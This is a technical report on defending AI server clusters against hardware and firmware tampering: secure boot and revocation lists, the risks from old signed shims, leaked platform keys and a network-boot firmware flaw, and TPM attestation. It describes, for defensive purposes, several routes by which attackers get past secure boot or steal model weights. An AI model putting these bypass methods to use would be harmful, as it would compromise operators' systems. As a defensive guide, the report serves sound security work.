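# Protecting AI hardware against tampering: secure boot, TPM attestation, buying from several vendors, and recomputing results on different hardware

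## Where AI hardware can be tampered with, and what each control is meant to do

Hardware tampering is the unauthorised alteration of a computer's physical parts or their firmware. Firmware is the software, stored in a device, that starts and runs the device below the operating system. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Nearly every part of an AI cluster, a group of servers that train or run AI models together, contains firmware. An attacker who alters it gains a lasting foothold, because the change survives reinstalling the operating system, and ordinary security software may not detect it from the layer above.

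Operators have four main controls against this: secure boot, attestation with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), buying from several vendors, and recomputing results on different hardware. How much each one helps depends on which part the attacker altered, at what stage of its life cycle, and why.

### The parts of an AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a good example because the company publishes a description of its hardware and a list of its firmware. It is a single server built around eight accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The table is based on that hardware description.

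| Part | In the DGX B200 | What it does | Code it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Two Intel Xeon chips with 56 cores each | Runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators | Boot firmware first, then the operating system and drivers |
| Boot firmware | A program in a memory chip on the motherboard | Prepares memory and devices, then loads the operating system | Runs on the host processor |
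| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | A small separate computer | Controls power, console and firmware updates | Its own system software |
| Accelerators | Eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total, joined by two switch chips | Do the arithmetic of training and running models | GPU firmware, switch firmware, and the firmware of a second management controller |
| Network cards | Eight cards for traffic between servers, each up to 400 gigabits a second | Carry data between servers | Card firmware |
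| Storage | Two boot drives and eight data drives | Hold the operating system and cached data | Firmware in each drive's controller |

The full firmware list in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has 25 entries, including power supplies, signal repeaters and the TPM. Some entries are alternatives for the same slot. Eight other companies' names appear in the list: Delta, LiteOn, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. A customer who places a single order with NVIDIA therefore depends on products from at least nine firms.

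This list gives no firmware versions for the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 network cards, although an earlier NVIDIA release, *Version 25.02.5*, did. An operator who builds an inventory from the newer list alone will leave out the cards that carry the cluster's traffic.

According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, an administrator can update the server's firmware remotely through the BMC's network interface. Whoever takes over the BMC therefore has a route to other parts of the machine that bypasses the operating system. Larger installations add more such computers. For its rack-scale GB200 system, NVIDIA also lists update files for the switch trays, which have their own operating system, boot firmware and BMC, and for the shelves that supply power.

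### Where tampering can enter

The earliest opportunities for tampering are chip design and then fabrication, when a designer, the supplier of a bought-in circuit block or someone at the factory can add a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that misbehaves under conditions the attacker has chosen. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, note that the manufacturer has access to both the design and the supply chain, and that a trojan can serve any of an attacker's aims. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that trojans in accelerators could corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information. They cite an academic survey for this and describe no case from a working data centre. A trojan added to the design would be in every chip made from it, and firmware checks would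 not detect it because the firmware would be genuine.

During assembly, a contractor solders the chips onto boards and loads their first firmware. Someone at the contractor can swap or add a component, or load altered code. Anyone who handles a crate in transit can do the same, but only to the machines in that crate.

Firmware updates create opportunities for tampering for as long as the server is in use. *Asset*, an online threat model for boot firmware, describes two weaknesses. If the firmware's memory chip is not locked, an attacker with access can change its contents directly. An attacker can also install a malicious image through the normal update process if that process does not authenticate what it receives. A stolen signing key is worse than either weakness, because the malicious update then carries a valid signature.

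Finally, an intruder or an insider can tamper with hardware during daily operation. Banerjee and colleagues sort such attackers by access. The weakest can only send requests to the AI service from outside. Others have privileged software access, such as administrator rights or control of firmware, or can run their own workload on the same hardware and observe it. The strongest have physical access to the machine. Smith and Ingram cite research in which an attacker with physical access to a GPU extracts an entire neural network from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the link between the host processor and its devices. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, mentions an inexpensive tool, a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device.

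These routes differ greatly in difficulty. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the feasibility of many kinds of attack from 1 to 5 for attackers of different strength. The experts gave software supply-chain attacks high ratings for all attackers. They rated compromising the hardware supply chain as much harder for weaker attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-running presence. The ratings are expert judgements about the theft of research ideas, not counts of incidents. RAND's 2024 study found that experts disagreed far more about supply-chain and physical attacks than about ordinary hacking.

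### What the attacker wants

One aim of tampering is to change a system's results. Security engineers call protection against this "integrity". *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, defines it for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. In hardware, an attacker could make an accelerator return wrong numbers for certain inputs, or alter a model while it sits in memory. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers once wanted mainly access and data, but increasingly want to change results, for example by lowering accuracy or causing a flood of false alarms.

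An attacker may instead want to copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND studied only this kind of theft, reasoning that the weights are the product of all the computing, data and research that went into training, while a thief needs little more than the computing power to run them. A server can keep working normally and returning correct answers while it leaks the weights.

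An attacker may also just want to stop the service. A successful firmware attack can leave a machine inoperable, perhaps permanently or until the original manufacturer reprograms it, according to the NIST abstract reprinted in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*. Wrecking a server may well take less skill than stealing from it unnoticed, so RAND's estimates for theft do not directly apply to sabotage.

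### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Both secure boot and attestation depend on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different number. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello", which differs by one bit, gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. A computer can therefore check a file by comparing its hash with the stored hash of the correct version.

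A digital signature removes the need to hold the right hash for every future update, which would be impractical. Suppose a maker publishes 3 and 33 as its public key and keeps 7 secret as its private key. Its new BMC firmware has the hash 4 (real hashes are far larger).

1. To sign, the maker raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16, and that is the signature.
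2. The server receives the firmware and the signature. It computes the hash itself and gets 4. It then raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is also 4, so it accepts the update.
3. An attacker alters the firmware, and its hash becomes 5. The old signature still leads to 4, so the server refuses. The correct signature for 5 would be 14, but computing it takes the secret 7.

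This is the RSA signature scheme with small numbers. Anyone can work out the 7 from a number as small as 33, so real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more.

The example has a gap at step 2. If the attacker can replace the public key stored in the server, or the program that checks the signature, a forged signature will pass. A second program could check the first, but then something has to check the second. The chain has to end in a component that nothing else checks and that everyone assumes works correctly, which is called the root of trust. Designers commonly put it in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, or in a separate chip. A server often needs more than one root of trust. TechTarget points out that a disk controller with its own processor and firmware may need a chain of trust independent of the host's. NVIDIA lists separate root-of-trust firmware for the DGX B200's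 BMC, its boot firmware and its GPU tray.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the file. The file may still contain a flaw, or the key may have been stolen.

### What the four controls do

Secure boot stops a machine from running any start-up program that lacks an accepted signature or hash. TPM attestation sends a separate computer, the verifier, signed measurements of the start-up code that ran. The verifier compares them with the values it expects from an untampered machine. Buying from several vendors keeps one compromised product line from reaching every server. Recomputation repeats a calculation on other hardware. If the results differ by more than harmless rounding can explain, something went wrong in at least one of the runs.

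NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* set three goals for firmware: protecting it against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that occur, and recovering from attacks. Secure boot mainly serves the first goal, and attestation mainly serves the second. None of the four controls repairs a machine, so an operator needs a separate way to restore clean firmware.

Published ratings of these controls are not very useful. AATMF's *Hardware Supply Chain*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks on AI, rates attestation and secure boot together as "high" and vendor diversity as "medium". It gives no evidence for either rating and does not rate recomputation. A single rating also doesn't show which attacks a control stops, and a control that stops an altered boot program may do nothing about a trojan in the silicon.

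### How to judge them

A control has to be judged against a specific attacker, and RAND's scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, gives a shared way to describe attackers. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce it, OC1 is an amateur with some security knowledge, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 covers ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and also insiders, who have far less money and skill but significant access. OC4 is a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the backing of a state; the leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most, with about a thousand people, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. RAND pairs each step with a security level, up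 to SL5 for defence against OC5. The steps are thresholds on a continuum, and RAND reports that experts agreed much less about the top two than about the rest.

Five questions then make the controls comparable.

- Which attacks does the control prevent? The answer has to say which part of the server and which point of entry it covers, and which of the attacker's aims.
- Which attacks does it only reveal? Discovery after the fact may be enough for a wrong result, which the operator can discard and compute again. It is of little use once the weights have left the building.
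- What access and skill defeat it? A control that holds against a remote OC3 group may fail against one technician with a key to the server room.
- What must the operator still trust? There is always something, whether a chip maker, the holder of a signing key or the verifier, and two controls that trust the same thing can fail together.
- What does it cost? Equipment is only part of the bill. Even with parallel updating, NVIDIA puts the time to install its 26.07.1 firmware at about 69 minutes for the DGX B200's processor tray and 11 for its GPU tray, and an operator has to find that time on every server, at every release.

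## Setting up secure boot and keeping its revocation list current

On servers, secure boot is a feature of UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), the standard that nearly all modern boot firmware follows. The firmware keeps two lists. The allowed list, db, holds the hashes of approved start-up programs and the certificates of approved signers. The revocation list, dbx, holds hashes and certificates that the machine must no longer accept. A certificate contains a signer's public key, so a single certificate in db admits everything that signer has signed. The firmware runs a start-up program only if db admits it and dbx does not exclude it.

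Most computer makers put Microsoft's certificates in db at the factory, according to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a July 2026 analysis by the Slovak security company ESET. Some of these certificates cover Microsoft's own software, such as the Windows bootloader. Others cover programs that third parties submit to Microsoft for signing, and Linux servers normally depend on such programs. Microsoft therefore has considerable influence over what a server can run at start-up, even if the server never runs Windows.

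### How a Linux server starts

Every Linux distribution compiles its own bootloader, and each version has a different hash. Having Microsoft sign every version would be too slow, so distributions use a shim, a small program that Microsoft signs once and that then checks the distribution's own software. A typical boot has three checks.

1. The firmware loads the shim. It checks the shim's signature against Microsoft's third-party certificate in db and makes sure that dbx does not exclude it.
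2. The shim contains a certificate from the distribution's maker, such as Debian, Canonical or Red Hat. It uses this certificate to check GRUB 2, the bootloader that finds and loads the operating system.
3. GRUB 2 checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, against the same certificate and hands over control.

If Red Hat fixes a flaw in its kernel, it can sign the new version with its own key and ship it immediately, without involving Microsoft or changing the lists in the firmware.

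An operator can extend the chain with a Machine Owner Key (MOK), which the shim accepts alongside the distribution's certificate. ESET says that changing the list of these keys requires physical access while secure boot is on. On a server, the BMC's remote console can usually replace a local keyboard and screen, so the operator can change the list remotely, but so can anyone else who controls the BMC.

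AI servers often need such a key for their accelerator drivers. With secure boot on, the kernels of the main distributions load only drivers with an accepted signature, and accelerator drivers often come from outside the distribution. An operator who compiles a driver on site has to sign it and enrol the key. Otherwise the server will start normally but its accelerators will not work.

On many Linux distributions, the signatures do not cover the initial ramdisk, a small file system that GRUB 2 loads together with the kernel. Someone who can alter the ramdisk can run programs with full privileges early in the boot process, and all three checks will still pass. An operator can prevent this by packing the kernel and the ramdisk into a single signed file.

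### Withdrawing a signature

When researchers find a flaw in a signed start-up program, its signature remains valid, so the usual remedy is to add the program's hash to dbx, the revocation list. This works for one program, but a flaw in GRUB 2 affects every distribution's builds, and each build has its own hash that must be added.

The response to BootHole, a GRUB 2 flaw disclosed in 2020, added 150 hashes and three certificates to dbx, according to Red Hat's bootloader team, which ESET quotes. These took up about 10 kB of the 32 kB that UEFI machines typically have for revocations. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, plus 16 bytes to identify who added it, so the hashes need 7,200 bytes, and the certificates account for most of the rest. With earlier revocations and the way UEFI merges its lists, dbx could reach almost 15 kB. That would leave about 17 kB, enough for some 350 more hashes, or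 for another set of revocations as large as BootHole's with 7 kB to spare.

The revocation list ran short of space again after BlackLotus, malware that got past secure boot through flawed versions of the Windows bootloader. Microsoft and its partners responded to both cases by adding ways to revoke versions instead of individual files. Linux uses Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each program carries a generation number inside its signed file, and developers raise the number when they ship a security fix. The server stores the lowest number it will accept for each program. If a fix takes GRUB 2 from generation 3 to 4, setting the minimum to 4 blocks every older build.

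The shim enforces this minimum, not the firmware. Distributions can therefore update it faster than dbx, but only shim 15.3 and later support SBAT. An attacker who swaps in an older shim avoids the version check. SBAT therefore protects a server only if dbx, or the choice of certificates in db, blocks those older shims.

### The forgotten shims

ESET found 11 such shims, all at version 0.9 or below, in Linux distributions, PC diagnostic tools and other utilities. At least one dated from 2013. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) quotes a report that secure boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. That claim applies to machines that accepted Microsoft's third-party certificate, and ESET's analysis describes no attack that used these shims.

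An attacker could use existing flaws, because each shim accepts a set of older programs, many of which have public vulnerabilities. The set ranges from fewer than ten programs for specialised software to nearly a hundred for a well-known distribution. The Oracle Linux shim, for example, accepts a version of GRUB 2 with a feature designed to load unsigned code. ESET demonstrated the bypass on a machine with secure boot switched on.

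The old shims also undo newer protections. Shims before version 0.9 ignore the operator's own list of revoked MOKs. ESET describes a company that revokes one of its old keys and re-signs everything with a new one. An attacker could bring in a version 0.8 shim that Microsoft had signed for Finland's Matriculation Examination Board, and the company's revoked programs would load again. In shims up to version 0.9, an attacker can also make the check for revoked certificates examine the wrong data. The shim's developers had fixed this flaw about ten years earlier, but the signatures on the old copies remained valid.

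To use the bypass, an attacker must be able to write to the part of the disk from which the firmware loads start-up programs. That normally takes administrator rights on a running server, and otherwise physical access. The attacker can bring a copy of the affected software if the server doesn't have it. The bypass lets an intruder who already has administrator rights install a bootkit, which is malware that runs before the operating system and can hide from it, but it is of little use for breaking in.

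Microsoft's third-party certificate from 2011 expired on 27 June 2026, but firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. Anything signed under the certificate therefore stays valid until someone revokes it or removes the certificate from db. If firmware did enforce the date, any Linux server that relied only on the 2011 certificate would have failed to start the next day.

ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026 to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The parties published the revocations 113 days later, on 9 June, after postponing them from 19 May. Owners then still had to install the update. More cases are likely, because public records of signed shims begin only in 2017 and nobody can reliably say how many older ones remain.

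### Leaked keys and unsafe signed tools

Changes to db and dbx need authorisation from higher-level keys. The highest is the platform key, which the computer maker normally installs. In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported a failure at this level, which it named PKfail. Hundreds of products had shipped with a test key from AMI, a supplier of boot firmware, even though the key was labelled as not to be trusted. The private half had leaked, so an attacker with administrator rights could use it to add a new certificate to db and then sign malware that the server would accept. Keeping dbx current does not prevent this, so the operator has to replace the platform key. The operator should also check the key's label on every new server model.

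In 2025, Binarly reported CVE-2025-3052 (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws), a flaw in a firmware-update tool that Microsoft had signed. The tool handled a stored setting unsafely, so an attacker with administrator rights could use it to switch off the signature checks. Microsoft revoked 14 hashes in response. CERT/CC describes a broader class of signed programs that attackers can misuse, including UEFI shells, which are command-line tools for diagnostics before the operating system starts. If a signed tool can change memory or load drivers without strict access controls, an attacker can use it to run unverified code.

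### Choosing which keys to accept

These failures all suggest that the factory list of certificates is too broad for an AI cluster. A cluster may run a single operating-system image on thousands of identical servers, while its firmware accepts diagnostic tools and exam software that the cluster will never use, so the operator can narrow the list.

| Choice | What the firmware accepts | Main cost |
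|---|---|---|
| Keep both of Microsoft's third-party certificates (2011 and 2023) | Everything signed under either one, unless dbx excludes it | Little work at first, then a rollout for every revocation |
| Keep only the 2023 certificate | Programs with the newer signature | Older Linux images and expansion cards may stop working at start-up |
| Enrol only the operator's own keys | Programs that the operator has signed or listed | Signing every update, guarding the key and approving each card's driver |

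Adding a MOK is not on the list because it lets the server accept more programs without blocking any of the old shims that Microsoft signed.

Driver compatibility is the main obstacle to removing Microsoft's certificates. Network and storage cards often carry a driver that the boot firmware runs before the operating system starts. The firmware also checks this driver against db, and many card makers rely on Microsoft's third-party signature. Without the certificate, a server may be unable to boot from its network card. The operator can add each driver's hash to db instead, but a card firmware update that changes the driver requires a new entry. This is manageable when the servers are identical, because one hash covers every card with the same driver version.

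An operator that uses its own keys also takes on the risk behind PKfail, because anyone who steals the signing key can sign a bootkit for the whole cluster. The key should therefore be kept in a dedicated hardware device that requires more than one person to use it. Someone then has to sign every new bootloader and kernel, including urgent fixes.

For a cluster with one or two operating-system images and a small platform team, enrolling its own keys is probably worth the work. For a more mixed cluster, removing the 2011 certificate seems better. This excludes all the old shims, including those that nobody has found, and takes no space in dbx. Even an operator who keeps the 2011 certificate should add the 2023 one, because Microsoft signed new submissions with the old key only until it expired. A server without the newer certificate will refuse shims that carry only the newer signature.

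### Testing and rolling out changes

The UEFI standard includes an audit mode for finding problems before enforcing secure boot. In this mode, the firmware checks each start-up program and records the result, but it runs the program even if the check fails, so the mode offers no protection. Support varies between products, and entering audit mode removes the platform key, so it belongs on a test machine. Measured boot provides a better permanent record of start-up code, and operators can use it while enforcing secure boot.

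Revocations need more care than most updates because they can stop a server from starting. In 2020, Red Hat's fixes for BootHole left some servers unable to boot. In August 2024, a Microsoft update raised the SBAT minimum, and some computers with both Windows and Linux could no longer start Linux.

1. List every shim and bootloader in use, including those in network-boot images, installation media and rescue tools, and compare them with the new revocations.
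2. Replace whatever the new list will block, everywhere, before touching dbx.
3. Apply the update to one server of each hardware configuration. Start it from disk, from the network and from the rescue image.
4. Extend the update to about one server in a hundred, wait through at least one normal restart, and then continue in batches.
5. Read the lists back from each server to confirm the change. ESET names the Linux Vendor Firmware Service as a source of updates and a script called uefi-dbx-audit for checking dbx. A read-only variable, SbatLevelRT, shows the SBAT minimum in force.

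Step 2 prevents most failed boots. An operator can easily update the running servers but forget the rescue image, which then fails to boot when someone needs it. Undoing a revocation is also awkward, because the usual way is to restore the factory keys from the firmware's setup menu, which removes any other changes the operator has made to the lists.

Labour depends mostly on how much an operator can automate. Changing a key by hand at the console of each of 1,000 servers, at five minutes per server, would take 83 hours. Writing and testing a script to do it through the BMC might take a few days. If one server in 200 then failed to start and took half an hour to repair, that would add two and a half hours. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that the labour is modest for a uniform cluster and grows with each additional hardware configuration.

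Updating boot firmware disrupts work more than updating the revocation list, because servers have to stop. NVIDIA gives 69 minutes for updating the DGX B200's processor tray, so updating 1,000 servers loses 1,150 server-hours, or 9,200 accelerator-hours. The operator can combine the update with other maintenance, but an urgent fix can't always wait.

### CVE-2026-97631: a flaw in the network-boot code

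An urgent fix of this kind arrived in October 2026 for CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II. Most makers of boot firmware, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, build on this open-source code. The flaw is in the driver for PXE, which starts a computer with software from the network. The driver copies incoming network error messages into a 504-byte space without properly checking their length, so a longer message overwrites the memory next to it.

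Secure boot does not prevent this because the flawed driver is a legitimate part of the firmware, as ilsoftware.it's *UEFI, falla nel PXE nascosta per 16 anni* explains. Its signature is valid, and the attack takes place while the driver is running. Google's researchers demonstrated the attack in a laboratory. Their code disabled the firmware's signature checks, and the machine started an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

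The attacker needs no password, but several things have to be true:

- The server's firmware contains the flawed driver.
- The server is booting from the network at that moment.
- The attacker can get a message to it, which firewalls and separate networks may prevent.
- To run code, the attacker must also know the exact firmware build. Without that knowledge, the attack can still crash the machine and stop it from starting.

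Accounts differ on how hard the last condition is to meet. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) calls the attack simple, because boot firmware lacks the defences against memory errors that operating systems have. But in TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*, Jesse Michael of the firmware security company Eclypsium says an attacker has to work out specific memory addresses, and so must adapt the attack to each model, version and configuration. This should slow down anyone attacking many different companies. It protects an AI cluster much less, because an attack that works on one server will probably work on every other server with the same firmware.

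AI clusters are also likely to use network boot, the affected function. Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL*, a 2024 report on nine earlier flaws in EDK II's network code, notes that network boot is popular in data centres and high-performance computing, where a cluster may have hundreds or thousands of servers. A cluster is exposed whenever it boots using PXE, which may be at every restart or only when the operating system is installed.

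The malicious code runs once and does not survive a restart by itself, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. But it can install code that does. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warns that the malware would survive even replacing the disk, which is true of a firmware implant but not of the initial attack.

#### An early disclosure

Google found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system based on its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Early reports said it was 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when developers copied the mistake into the code for IPv6, the newer internet protocol. After Quarkslab reported the earlier flaws, several projects ran automated tests on the same network code but didn't find this one. The Hacker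 News reports that the package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

The researchers had planned to publish in January 2027 to give manufacturers time to prepare. But in September, AMI posted a proposed fix publicly on GitHub, which revealed where the flaw was. TianoCore, the community that maintains EDK II, adopted the fix on 15 October and published an advisory on 22 October with a severity score of 9.5 out of 10.

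The vendors' first statements did not establish which products were affected. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Intel found no affected products among those it still supports, but warned that motherboard makers might have added the code themselves. Arm said the flaw did not directly affect its products. AMD, AMI, Phoenix, Microsoft and Amazon had not answered Ars Technica's questions when the news site published its article. The hosting company Hetzner opened an investigation on 28 October and advised customers not to restart machines that use PXE.

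#### Patches and exploitation

By early December, some servers had fixes. HPE lists corrected firmware dated 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), and Anthropic expects the full rollout to take months. ilsoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports that Supermicro has also published updates for several models. Even HPE's customers therefore had no corrected firmware to install for roughly six to ten weeks while the flaw was publicly visible.

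No one had reported a real attack by 2 December, and the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) mentions reports of exploit code in three public repositories. It is unclear whether that code can do more than crash a server, but operators shouldn't assume there will be no attacks.

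The repair needs only new firmware, with no change to keys, certificates or dbx, so it is simpler than the repair for BootHole. But a server whose maker no longer supports it may never get the new firmware. Until a fix arrives, operators can turn off network boot where they don't need it and keep the network for installing servers separate from the one that carries users' jobs. After the 2024 flaws, Sarvepalli of CERT/CC also recommended that suppliers consider moving from PXE to UEFI HTTPS Boot, which encrypts the connection and lets the server check where the software comes from. HTTPS Boot still relies on network code in the firmware, which may have its own flaws.

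### What secure boot still stops

HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit and now leads research at the security company Dragos, sees CVE-2026-97631 as a problem for the whole chain of trust. He told Ars Technica that an attacker who takes control this early may still have access to sensitive components such as the TPM, and could use that access to break disk encryption. He also expects the flaw to persist indefinitely on unsupported machines. Both points are convincing. The firmware that does the checking is part of secure boot's root of trust, and operators have little means of testing it.

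The defenders' case rests on what an attacker now has to do, which includes tailoring the attack, as Michael points out. ESET, whose own findings are among the most damaging, thinks the trend is in the right direction because each disclosure removes more of the old shims, and SBAT and public review make it easier to track what needs revoking. This holds only for servers that receive the updates, since all 11 shims still work on a server with a dbx from 2025.

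On a well-maintained server, secure boot still blocks the simplest attacks on start-up code. The server won't run an altered bootloader or kernel, whether an intruder with administrator rights installed it or someone tampered with a network-boot image in transit. The attacker has to find a signed program with an unrevoked flaw, steal a key or exploit the firmware. Before the June 2026 revocations, a capable professional could have used the forgotten shims as the flawed signed program. That route now requires new research or a server that missed the update.

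An insider with access to the firmware's setup menu can also switch secure boot off, perhaps in only a few minutes. In a 2026 note on a different firmware flaw, Sarvepalli advises organisations to review their secure boot configuration and monitor changes to the boot entries, the firmware's list of what to start. For a cluster, this means using a separate computer to compare every server's settings with an approved copy after each restart, because an attacker who controls a server can falsify what its operating system reports.

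## Checking a server's start-up with TPM attestation

Attestation gives an operator a record of a server's start-up that the server's own operating system cannot rewrite. It builds on measured boot, in which each start-up program hashes the next one before running it. Measured boot does not stop altered programs from running. The hashes go into the TPM, a security chip or firmware function with its own keys. The TPM later signs a report of the hashes for the verifier. SUSE (2025), a Linux vendor, warns that TPM use can be off by default, in which case measured boot records nothing.

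The TPM keeps the hashes in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). TPM 2.0 defines 24 of them, numbered 0 to 23. Any program can add a hash to the registers used during start-up, but it can't set them to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears them.

### From enrolment to admission

1. Enrol the TPM. Its manufacturer gives it a unique endorsement key, usually with a certificate. The TPM also creates an attestation key for signing reports. The operator's registration server confirms that both keys belong to the same TPM, and the operator records which server contains it.
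2. Measure each stage. Before running the bootloader, the firmware hashes it, adds the hash to a PCR and writes an entry in an event log. The bootloader does the same for the kernel.
3. Send a challenge. The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
4. Sign the PCR values. The TPM signs the requested values together with the random number. This signed report is a quote.
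5. Replay the event log. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It then recalculates the PCR values from the log, and they must match the quote.
6. Compare the log entries with the expected measurements, called reference values.
7. Admit the server to the cluster or quarantine it.

The random number in step 3 prevents replay. Without it, an intruder could save a quote from a clean start-up, install an altered bootloader and keep sending the old quote.

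According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of a widely used open-source attestation program, an endorsement certificate contains nothing that identifies the computer that the TPM is in. By default, Keylime does not verify which server it is communicating with either. An attacker could therefore enrol a clean machine's TPM under the name of a compromised server. Operators can prevent this with an inventory that links each server to its TPM's key, or with a manufacturer's certificate that contains the server's serial number.

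Flaws in the registration software can undermine attestation. CIRCL (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a Keylime flaw that let an attacker register a different TPM under an existing server's identifier and so take over its identity. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) also notes that users have to trust the registration server without proof. If someone compromises that server, every attestation record that depends on a false registration becomes worthless.

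Step 7 is easy to neglect. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, argues that a verifier has to grant or withhold privileges, because a log that nobody reads does not improve security. One practical way to do this is to encrypt the model weights on disk and have a key server release the key only to servers that pass the check, so that a server that fails can't read the weights. If a server fails a later check, Keylime can isolate it by revoking its network and disk keys.

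### How the registers record the sequence

The TPM updates a PCR with this rule:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. The old value is part of the input, so the final value depends on every measurement and on the order in which they arrived.

For example, suppose that H divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder, and that the PCR starts at 00. The firmware's measurement is 12, the bootloader's is 45 and the kernel's is 30. An altered bootloader's measurement is 50.

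| | Expected start-up | Altered bootloader | Kernel measured before bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0012 gives 12 | 0012 gives 12 | 0012 gives 12 |
| Stage 2 | 1245 gives 81 | 1250 gives 86 | 1230 gives 66 |
| Stage 3 | 8130 gives 79 | 8630 gives 94 | 6645 gives 49 |

The verifier expects 79, so it detects both the altered bootloader and the changed order. If the attacker also edits the event log to show the original 12, 45 and 30, replaying the log gives 79. But the TPM has signed 94, so the verifier can detect the edit from the mismatch.

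With this toy function, an attacker whose altered bootloader has brought the PCR to 86 could hide the change by adding a third measurement of 15, which would bring the PCR back to 79. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

The TPM does not check where a measurement comes from. Any program on the server can add entries, and the log will still match the quote. Keylime explains that adding entries does little to hide an altered start-up program, because the program's measurement is already in the register and further entries cannot remove it.

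### Which registers to check

A standard from the Trusted Computing Group assigns the first eight PCRs to the firmware. Linux bootloaders and the kernel use some of the others. These are the most useful ones for a Linux server that starts through GRUB 2:

| PCR | What it records | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Boot firmware code | Require known versions |
| 1 | Firmware settings and hardware configuration | Check selected log entries, because some differ between servers |
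| 2 | Drivers loaded from expansion cards | Require known versions |
| 4 | Start-up programs, including the shim and GRUB 2 | Require exact hashes |
| 7 | Secure boot settings, db, dbx and the certificates that admitted each program | Require the approved configuration |
| 8 and 9 | GRUB 2's commands and the files it loads | Require exact hashes for the kernel and initial ramdisk, and check the commands |
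| 10 | Files measured while Linux runs | Check repeatedly, if at all |

PCR 7 shows whether secure boot was on when the server last started, and whether the server has the current revocation list. PCR 9 covers the initial ramdisk, which many distributions leave unsigned. But those distributions often build the ramdisk on each server, so its hash may differ between servers. A cluster operator can avoid this by building one ramdisk centrally and distributing it.

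#### The test of an old bootloader

Suppose a cluster has updated to a patched version of GRUB 2, but nobody has revoked the old version. An intruder with administrator rights reinstalls the old version. The shim accepts it because the Linux distributor signed both versions with the same key.

PCR 7 records the certificate used to verify GRUB 2. This certificate is the same for both versions, so the PCR's value does not change, and a policy that checks only signing authorities will pass the server. PCR 4 records a hash of the program itself, which differs between versions. A policy that checks exact code hashes will fail the server, provided the operator has removed the old version's hash from the reference values. Keylime recommends exact hashes for this reason.

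Microsoft's 2011 certificate admitted both the forgotten shims that ESET found and many newer ones, so a rule that looks only for that certificate would miss the forgotten shims. Newer shims also record in PCR 7 the certificate they use to check the next program, so comparing the whole register might reveal that an old shim had replaced a newer one. Checking the shim's exact hash would reveal the swap either way.

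Checking PCR 4 takes more upkeep because its value changes with every bootloader version, whereas PCR 7 usually stays the same when a distribution ships a new bootloader under the same key. The extra work seems worthwhile for a cluster with one or two operating-system images.

### Accepting new hardware

A server may contain altered parts when it arrives, before the operator has taken any measurements. In the NIST guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34), Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tested a way to check for this on laptops and servers from several makers, including a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a server built on an Intel board.

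The method relies on a platform certificate, which the manufacturer creates and signs at the factory. The certificate lists the computer's components, with details such as maker, model and serial number. It also identifies the TPM by its endorsement certificate, so a platform certificate from another computer fails the check.

1. The operator connects the new server to a quarantine network and obtains its platform certificate, either from the machine itself or from the manufacturer.
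2. A program checks the certificate's signature against the manufacturer's root certificate.
3. The program reads the server's actual components and its TPM identity and compares them with the certificate.
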